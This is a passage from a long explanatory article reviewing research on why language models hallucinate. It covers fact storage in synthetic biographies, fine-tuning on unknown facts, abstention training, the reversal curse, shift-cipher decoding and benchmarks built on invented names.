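This happens because the network can predict the employer from details other than the name. In the fixed order, the employer always comes after the birth date, city, university and major. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities make more than 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the first two sentences nearly always identify the person. The network can learn "born on this date in this city, so works at Meta" without connecting Meta to the name. If it does, it can't retrieve the employer when a question gives only the name.

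Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training simple classifiers to read attributes from the network's internal activations. In the model trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, a classifier could identify the employer near the start, before the text had stated any attribute. Birth dates were the one exception to the first model's failure to answer questions. It answered 33% of the birth-date questions, which fits this explanation because the birth date always came right after the name.

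This failure differs from a missing fact because the training text contains the answer. The model can reproduce it given the right lead-in but still answers a plain question wrongly. A corpus count would class such a fact as well covered, since it appeared hundreds of times in training.

A fact need not appear in many forms if similar facts do. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original group, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Seeing varied text about some people apparently teaches the network to attach attributes to names, which it then does for everyone. Replacing the celebrities with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did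 not help, so the varied text has to resemble the text about the original group.

Mixing questions about half the people into the training text from the start also worked. The model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even though each person had only one biography. Training has to include something like questions before the way the model stores the facts becomes fixed. Web text contains many questions and is varied, which is probably why finished models don't fail as completely as those in the first row of the table.

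### When confidence about strangers appears

A model that has learned to attach facts to names may also attach them to names it has never seen. Zucchet and colleagues studied when this starts. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and learned facts about 64,000 people from biographies with varied wording. The test sentences for each person used wordings the model had not seen for that person, so it couldn't rely on reciting memorised sentences.

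They compared the model's prediction penalty on attributes with a "no-knowledge baseline". This is the penalty for a model that knows how common each birthplace or employer is but nothing about individuals. Learning went through three stages:

1. The model quickly learned the general statistics and reached the baseline.
2. It then stayed there for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
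3. Finally, it began to learn which attributes belonged to whom.

During the long middle stage, the attention layers learn to carry information from the name to the place where the model must produce the attribute. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had finished the stage, and the plateau disappeared. Until those connections exist, an error about someone's employer does little to change how the network processes that person's name.

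Throughout training, they also tested the model on 16,000 people who appeared nowhere in its text. The penalty for these people rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau ended, just as the model was starting to learn facts about the others. Suppose there are 100 equally common majors. Spreading the probability evenly gives an average penalty of $\ln 100$, or 4.61. A model that puts 90% on one major, chosen without any information, and divides the rest equally has an average penalty of

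$$-0.01\ln 0.9 - 0.99\ln\frac{0.1}{99} \approx 6.83$$

For a person who was not in the training data, a model would name the right major about 1% of the time both during the plateau and after it. It would invent a major at either stage if asked, but false confidence appears only after the plateau. During the plateau, its probabilities would show that it was guessing.

Even after the plateau, the model was less confident about people who weren't in its training data than about those who were. That difference could be used to detect hallucinations or to train the model to abstain.

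This set-up may make overconfidence more likely than training on a web corpus would. The model is trained on the same 64,000 people repeatedly, so it is never penalised for overconfident predictions about new names, whereas a web corpus keeps introducing them. Zucchet and colleagues tried enlarging the population during training and report that it made no significant difference to these measurements. But they describe the experiment as preliminary, and a web corpus introduces new names on a far larger scale.

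### Teaching new facts to a finished model

Fine-tuning can fill gaps left by pretraining, but it does so slowly and damages other knowledge. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data limited the loss but didn't prevent the early drop. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on them from 50% to nearly 70%.

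The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, which transform each position's vector separately and seem to store most of the facts. A tiny network without attention, trained to match random keys to values, showed the same behaviour.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied real facts and a production-scale model, Google's PaLM 2-S. They first had to find out what the model knew. For each question they used ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples, and collected one greedy answer (always taking the most probable token) and 16 random samples per prompt. A fact counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. Known facts fell into three grades:

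- highly known, if every greedy answer was right;
- maybe known, if only some greedy answers were right;
- weakly known, if only random samples were ever right.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size but different composition, and tested it on other questions. In the basic version the model could not abstain, so every answer that didn't match the reference counted as an error. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised its fine-tuning set.

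| Fine-tuned on | All questions, best stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, best stop | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known facts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known facts | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

In the last row, the model that had memorised a set of unknown facts missed 44% of the questions it had originally answered correctly under every prompt. None of these questions was in the fine-tuning set, and gaps in the pretraining corpus cannot explain the errors, because the model had known the answers.

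Timing matters a great deal. The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones, and at the best stopping point, after five to ten passes, it had picked up only a few of them. Removing them from the set then made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model actually learned them. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula described accuracy fairly well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

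Here $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the set. Learning the unknown half of an evenly mixed set should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In such a run, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The same pattern held, more weakly, for kinds of question that weren't in the fine-tuning set. For example, learning unknown facts about where places are can increase errors about who founded a company.

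### Lost facts or a habit of guessing?

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers with no basis in what it knows. This doesn't fit the results for highly known facts very well, because a habit of guessing should do most harm where the model doesn't know the answer. The habit could conceivably override recall too, but damage to the stored facts is a more direct explanation.

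More recent work, such as *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), tends to treat these errors as a by-product of knowledge degrading during training. Kaplan et al. propose self-distillation, in which the model learns the new examples while an added penalty keeps its predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding by Sun et al. that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to produce the answer even in irrelevant contexts. A model that has just learned that somebody was born in Lima might then answer other questions with "Lima".

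The experiments differ on when training on new facts does harm. In the small biography model, old knowledge collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, but in PaLM 2-S the harm grew as the model learned them. Either the mechanisms differ or a tiny model trained on one kind of fact is much more fragile. I expect that fragility explains a good part of the difference, but neither experiment settles this.

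### How training teaches a model to answer anyway

The guessing explanation has much better support where the model really does lack the fact. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from a simple observation. If a fine-tuning example asks about something the base model has never learned, the network has no useful connection between the question and its answer. It can still lower its penalty by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

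$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer to example $i$, and $L$ is the penalty. $P$ is a distribution over answers that doesn't depend on the question. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the best $P$ gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues tested whether models fall back on this guess. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D, where the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, equally often. On those questions, giving B and C a probability of one half each leads to a penalty of $\ln 2$ per question, compared with $\ln 4$ for an even guess over all four letters, so the model can halve its penalty without learning any facts. On new questions, the model favoured the right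 letter when the subject was familiar, but its predictions moved towards half B and half C as the subjects became less familiar. A second model, whose unfamiliar examples had answers spread evenly over the four letters, moved towards an even guess instead.

The same mechanism can make a model abstain. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it increasingly gave wrong answers on unfamiliar subjects. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it learned to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to random questions, and it abstained about equally often whether or not it was likely to know the answer.

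The third model serves as a control, and it shows that training a model to say "I don't know" isn't enough. The training examples have to be questions that particular model can't answer correctly. The network must also have some signal of familiarity to learn from, because the second model generalized to new questions. This counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that a transformer has no internal way to distinguish ignorance from weak statistical support, although the signal is far from perfect.

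Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on answers written by human annotators or another model. If one of these answers gives a well-informed account of a minor politician whose career the base model never learned, the model can't connect the details to his name. It can still learn to answer questions of this kind with a confident paragraph of dates and offices. When a user asks about another obscure politician, the model writes such a paragraph, even though the gap in its pretraining text left it without the facts.

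Kang and colleagues also found a similar effect with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options then averages $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when it scored 0. In the second case, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer's chance of being right exceeds 60%.

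Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 test questions, it answered about 36 correctly and 22 incorrectly, compared with 43 and 57 for a model trained on the real answers. Accuracy on the attempted questions stayed at 61.8% even after 50 passes through the training data. This fits either explanation of the earlier damage, since a model trained to abstain on unknown examples neither practises guessing nor has to learn new facts.

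### From invented biographies to real models

Results from artificial data carry over to real models best when they concern a mechanism. Allen-Zhu and Li got much the same results when they repeated their work with a billion parameters and 20 million people, and they cite a confirmation by Jiang et al. on Llama-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. Varied wording therefore probably makes facts easier to recall in real models too. The specific accuracies carry over less well, because the models in the table of biographies were trained on each person's text hundreds of times, whereas a large model may be trained on an obscure obituary only once. The experiments show how much varied wording helps when memorisation is complete, but not how many mentions a model needs to learn a fact.

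Invented names may also make held-out people resemble those in the training data more than real names would. Allen-Zhu and Li built their names from 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames, so an average surname belongs to 100 people. If the network has already linked every part of a held-out person's name to someone's employer, a confident error is unsurprising. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the predictions for a held-out person, but they suggest that training the same network on more names would make held-out people harder to distinguish from those it was trained on. A real corpus contains many more names, but the networks trained on it are also much larger.

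The fine-tuning studies avoid some of these problems by using real facts. Gekhman and colleagues rejected invented facts because a model might process them differently. But they tested one model on short questions, with no other tasks included, and Kang and colleagues' main tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model. According to Gekhman and colleagues, other groups found similar effects with different methods, including better accuracy after fine-tuning on well-known facts than on obscure ones. They also report that the developers of Llama 3 matched their instruction-tuning examples to what the model had already learned. This matching is harder for long answers, because a single paragraph can mix facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't, and someone has to check each one separately.

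## Training experiments: rules applied outside the range of the examples

A model can't infer an invented person's employer from other facts, so its training text has to state it. Other answers follow by a rule from something the model has already learned. For example, a sentence naming a film's director answers both who directed the film and what that person directed. Researchers have tested whether models apply such rules by training them on one kind of case and asking about another.

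### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had GPT-4 invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts. In one set the name always came before the description, and in another it came after. Each set had 30 facts with 30 paraphrases of each. A third set gave its facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) answered new questions correctly.

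| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

A model that answers wrongly might still have partial knowledge, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability it assigned to the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference. Changing the model size or training settings didn't help, and neither did using a dataset more than ten times as large. Varied wording had made facts much easier to recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, but the paraphrases didn't help here because they all kept the original order.

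"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name 79% of the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked to name the child of each of those parents (for example, Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise), it succeeded for only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. This evidence is more tentative, because GPT-4's training text is secret and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about individuals. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

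GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when its prompt contains "A is B". The failure comes from how training changes the network. Learning to predict the next token in a sentence that names Daphne Barrington and then describes her adjusts the network to produce the description after the name, but not the name after the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified network in which one block of a weight matrix holds the forward links and another holds the reverse links. Training on forward statements alone leaves the second block at zero, so the right name scores no higher than any wrong one. This matches what Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3.

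Changing the training method can greatly reduce the reversal curse. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in text, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained in the usual way with the same amount of computation.

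These methods all make the model predict the name from the description during training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal works only if training includes this prediction. They found little evidence that a successful model stores a single record it can read in either direction. Its internal representations looked more like two separate entries. The methods therefore seem to add the missing direction without teaching the model that the relation is reversible.

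Coverage therefore depends on the order in which documents present a fact. Kandpal and colleagues' method for trivia questions, applied here, would count the documents that mention both Cruise and Pfeiffer. The question about his mother and the question about her son would get the same score, even if nearly every document named him first. Golovneva and colleagues expect the problem to persist even in a model trained on the entire internet, because so many facts are rare.

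A model that reversed every statement would make new mistakes, because "Daphne is a director" doesn't imply that every director is Daphne. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a question as a reversal test only if the original statement supports the inverse.

### The same cipher with a different shift

A prompt can state the rule for a shift cipher in full, whereas in the reversal experiments the model has to apply a rule that is never stated. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. If the letters are numbered from 1 to 26, the model can decode each one by subtracting the shift from its number and adding 26 if the result is below 1.

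McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 the same sentence encoded with a shift of 13 and with a shift of 12. The table shows how its first word is decoded.

| | Shift of 13 | Shift of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Coded word | Jryy | Iqxx |
| Letter numbers | 10, 18, 25, 25 | 9, 17, 24, 24 |
| After subtracting the shift | −3, 5, 12, 12 | −3, 5, 12, 12 |
| After adding 26 where needed | 23, 5, 12, 12 | 23, 5, 12, 12 |
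| Decoded word | Well | Well |

The whole sentence is "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it perfectly with the shift of 13, but with the shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right lengths, but "Wait" can't be correct because the coded word ends in a double letter.

Both versions take the same steps, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in web text, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts, each time naming the shift and showing an example. It decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 (the one Julius Caesar used) and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on every other shift, including 2.

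A sorting test helps check whether GPT-4 does worse on some tasks because they are rare in its training text. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which are mentioned about equally often, so sorting backwards is not much harder in itself. These frequencies come from the public C4 corpus because GPT-4's training text is secret.

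The answer matters as well as the task. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words. In one sentence with unlikely words, it replaced "Annathon" with "Annabeth" and "Copyright" with "Prophetic". McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

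Suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly. To use invented numbers, it gives the coded text a probability of 0.9 if the hidden word is the correct one and 0.05 if it is a particular wrong word. If the wrong word is 100 times as common in general, the model favors it by $0.05 \times 100$ to 0.9, or more than five to one. A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would have zero in place of 0.05, so word frequency wouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's errors should follow this pattern, not that it carries out the calculation.

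GPT-4 decoded words more accurately when it wrote out its steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested it on decoding seven-letter words. With a plain prompt, its accuracy was zero at most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%, which is what about 85% accuracy on each letter would produce. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent puzzle that used numbers instead of letters.

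GPT-4 could therefore do the necessary arithmetic but applied it unreliably to letters. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again from 20 to 25, since moving one letter forward undoes a shift of 25. Accuracy also spiked at 13, which takes the most steps but is the most common shift. It ranged from 26% when the hidden word was an improbable string such as "xcbrouw" to 70% when it was a common word. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model combines memorisation with a noisy form of reasoning, which seems a fair reading of all these results.

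Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, narrow the gap between common and rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes used more reasoning tokens for the rare version. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

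Later reasoning models weren't fully reliable either. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B failed on random nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded its test message correctly, though its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about the result because the decoded text made no sense in English. When asked to encode a text with a shift of 3, R1 wrote correct intermediate steps but gave the wrong final answer. This was a single query, so it doesn't show how often R1 fails in this way.

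### Changed tasks, lengths and formats

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many shift ciphers GPT-4 or o1 saw in training. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks. The models learned to apply two operations in sequence to a short string of letters and to write out each step. "Rotate" shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet, and "move" puts the first letter at the end. For example, rotating ABCD gives NOPQ, and then moving gives OPQN.

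The models got 100% of answers completely right, including the steps, on combinations that were in the training data, but they almost always failed on other combinations.

| Trained on | Tested on | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–move, move–rotate | move–move | 0.01% |
| rotate–rotate | rotate–move | 0% |
| rotate–rotate | move–move | 0% |

Only the first row tests whether a model can extend what it has learned. In the other two, the training data never shows the move operation, so no model trained from scratch can know what the instruction means, and any that passes does so by luck.

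The failure in the first row is more informative, but the figure overstates it, because one wrong letter makes a complete answer wrong. The intermediate steps were always correct, and the errors were all in the final answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the two operations in one order and tested it on the other, the final answers were always right but the steps never were. The order doesn't affect the result, since ABCD becomes OPQN either way, so a model can follow the order it was trained on and still reach the right answer.

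Changing the length or format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to match the trained length. Models trained only on one-step problems failed on two-step problems, and vice versa. Adding a random token to a prompt did more damage than deleting or replacing one, and changes to the string or the operations did more damage than changes elsewhere in the prompt.

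Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound on the average penalty $R$ for a model's predictions. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible penalty, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\Delta$ measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

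The bound doesn't establish their conclusion. It is an upper limit on error, so a large $\Delta$ allows failure but doesn't imply it. When the distributions don't overlap, the limit is more than $2B$, which is uninformative because the penalty can never exceed $B$. A test made up only of sums excluded from training also has a $\Delta$ of 1, yet a model that has learned to add would pass it. Whether a model fails depends on whether the rule it learned also covers the new cases, which $\Delta$ does not measure.

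### Do larger models extend rules further?

Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, in response to the concern that results from toy models may not hold for large ones. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, on the artificial tasks and saw similar trends.

This partly answers the objection about size, but not the more serious one about variety. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on three combinations of two operations is trained on no more rules than the smallest model. Those examples give little basis for treating "move" as an instruction that works in any position, whereas web text contains a vast number of procedures in many combinations. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on a few artificial tasks may also make it learn patterns specific to those tasks. Zhao and colleagues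 found that the model generalised quickly even when only about 1.5 in 10,000 fine-tuning examples were of the new kind.

Shift ciphers allow a more direct comparison, since rotating letters is one of Zhao and colleagues' two operations. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested finished models on all 25 shifts, using 25 common letter strings for each. The prompt briefly described the task and encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

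| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 93.6% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4% |

Size made a large difference within the Llama family, but OpenAI's reasoning model, o3-mini, did best, with only ten errors in 625 attempts at high reasoning effort. Even if all ten were on the same shift, it would still have decoded 15 of the 25 strings for that shift. So even these models, which are no longer the newest, show that language models can decode more than the three common shifts.

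The table doesn't show whether o3-mini extended the rule beyond its examples, though, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data and a developer can easily generate practice ciphers with every shift. Chen and colleagues also used only the most probable strings, which had been the easiest for earlier models, so the high score doesn't show that the bias towards probable answers has gone.

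Some errors also depend on the prompt. Chen and colleagues had each model write a general instruction for the task after seeing three example questions without answers. Using its own instruction raised the largest Llama model's score from 44.2% to 61.4%, with no further training. The largest models improved more on the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around the alphabet. A different prompt that asked the model to choose a strategy first lowered o3-mini's high-effort score to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to incorrectly formatted answers, so it shows little about whether the model could decode the cipher.

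### Letter counting: unfamiliar input or unsuitable model?

Kalai and colleagues mainly blame DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK on what they call a poor model. The term covers two problems. Either the network can't represent the rule at all, as with the trigram model, or it could but training hasn't fitted it well. For the first problem, let $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ be the lowest error rate on the validity test that any setting of the network's parameters could achieve. Their reduction then gives

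$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{opt}(\mathcal G) - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

where $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the valid and wrong answers to prompt $c$, and $\delta$ is miscalibration as before. Even the best setting can't do better than $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$, so more examples of the same questions wouldn't lower it. For the second problem, more or better training could help.

To tell whether an error comes from an unseen input or an unsuitable model, researchers should hold one fixed and change the other. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1, which counted correctly, does this only roughly, because R1 had extra training in writing out its reasoning. The prompt also asked for just the number, so V3 had to count without writing down the letters, while R1 could spell out the word before answering. V3 might have done better with a different prompt.

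Tokens make counting letters harder, but they don't remove all information about spelling. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and the models got 99.8% and 99.9% right, respectively. A model may therefore be able to spell a word but still miscount its letters when it has to give the total immediately. How often the answer appears in text could also matter. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29, and 30 is much more common in text than 29.

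Writing out the letters doesn't guarantee a correct count. As Kalai and colleagues print it, R1's reasoning spells DEEPSEEK as D-E-E-P-S-E-K, which leaves out one of the four Es. R1 still counted the Ds correctly, but counting the Es from that spelling would have given three.

### When a misapplied rule is a hallucination

Kalai and colleagues classify the miscount as an intrinsic hallucination, meaning one that contradicts the prompt. That is reasonable, since the word is in the prompt and the model states a false number as fact. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse also qualifies, because it is fluent and the model presents it as the decoded message, but the coded text doesn't support it. A user who couldn't decode the message would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

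Other failures are just errors. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to join the second letters of seven words, it produced PLEEGET instead of PARTIES. PLEEGET isn't a plausible English word, so a user would probably notice the problem. The wrong letter strings from Zhao and colleagues' models are similar.

A failed reversal is a hallucination only if the model gives a false answer, such as naming the wrong composer of an invented piece. If a model replies that it doesn't know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it has failed to use a fact it can recall in the other direction, but it has made no false claim. GPT-4's 67% failure rate on such questions is therefore not a hallucination rate.

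A model can also give a correct answer but explain it with false steps, as happened when Zhao and colleagues changed the order of the operations. If an assistant tells a user that it reached the answer through such steps, the steps are hallucinated, and a benchmark that grades only final answers will not detect them.

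## Tests of finished models: rare, recent and non-existent subjects

Most developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't check whether it contained a given fact. Researchers can get around this by asking models about things that don't exist. No corpus contains facts about a newly invented subject, so a model that describes one as real must be making the description up.

### Asking about invented names

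Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, generated 62,411 names by recombining pieces of real ones. For technical terms, they replaced half the words with others from the same collection, including some blended from two real words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", using a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". For events, places and creative works, they attached a rarer word to a common pattern, producing names such as "Battle for Wagner".

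They then searched for each name in Dolma, a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discarded any with an exact match. The remaining names could still be in use, because Dolma stops in 2023 and an exact search misses different wordings. They identify only one of the 21 models they tested, OLMo-7B, as trained on Dolma, but the other models' training text is also unlikely to contain much about subjects such as entermolecule chemistry.

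Jung and Gonen asked the models whether a thing exists, what it is or means, when it happened or first appeared, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response abstained, which included expressing doubt, asking for context or suggesting that the user meant something else. On a sample of 120 responses, it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that did not abstain. For the existence question, not abstaining means accepting that the thing is real. The table gives the rates for the six models tested on every name.

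| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
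| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

These averages weight 17 categories of names equally, although one category of medical terms supplies 45% of the names. Weighting each category by its number of names would raise Llama's rate on "What is it?" from 14% to about 19%.

The models invented answers about twice as often when asked what something is as when asked whether it exists. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. One of the made-up terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a model can infer from the words alone that the term means a skin inflammation caused by levamisole. The judge would count that explanation as a hallucination unless the model added a caveat. A model can't infer from the words when someone first identified the condition, so the answers about dates and places are better evidence of invention. Gemma 3 supplied a date in 77% of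 cases.

The wording of the question also matters, because "Where did it take place?" assumes that the event happened. The effect was clearest in GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with open weights. At its low reasoning setting, it accepted only 4.7% of a sample of invented events, places and works when asked directly whether they were real, but treated them as real 80.4% of the time when asked where they were. Llama 3.1, by contrast, accepted names as real more often than it supplied dates for them.

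### The same gap, different behaviour

Neither Llama 3.1 nor Gemma 3 had any facts about these names to learn from, so missing information can't explain why their hallucination rates differ by a factor of ten. The most likely cause is post-training. Kang and colleagues showed in fine-tuning experiments that it can teach a model either to answer unfamiliar questions or to decline them.

Google's own models differ almost as much. Gemma 3 12B is newer and slightly larger than Gemma 2 9B, but it invented answers more than four times as often. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, since the networks and their training data may also differ, and Jung and Gonen tested only post-trained versions. A direct test would compare several assistants built from the same base model.

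Larger models can store more facts, but they did not reliably abstain more on the invented events, places and works, about which no facts exist. The average abstention rate for the Qwen 3 family fell from 27% at 1.7 billion parameters to 10% at 14 billion, then returned to 27% at 32 billion. Llama's rate rose from 5% at 8 billion parameters to 21% at 70 billion.

Extra training in a specialist field had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B had a hallucination rate of 47%, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. But BioMistral's rate was 76%, higher than the general Mistral model's 67%. On invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM had a rate of 90%, compared with 64% for the general model. A specialist model may have learned to write fluently about its field without learning which terms the field uses.

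Reasoning models did badly on most questions that assumed an invented term was real. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) explained 67% of the invented terms as if they were real. According to Jung and Gonen, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining on AbstentionBench, a test that covers many kinds of unanswerable question. Jung and Gonen's own comparison is weaker evidence, because they didn't test the same models before and after reasoning training.

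They also report that GPT-OSS hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. But at medium effort it often ran out of tokens before answering, and they counted only finished responses. It finished only 25% of its answers about where invented terms came from, compared with nearly 100% at low effort. The terms for which it finished an answer may differ from the rest, so the lower rate doesn't show that longer reasoning helped.

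The two proprietary models also invented answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14% on a sample of terms and 32% on a sample of events, places and works, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 23% and 33%. Google has since released newer models, which these figures don't cover.

### How closely invented names resemble rare ones

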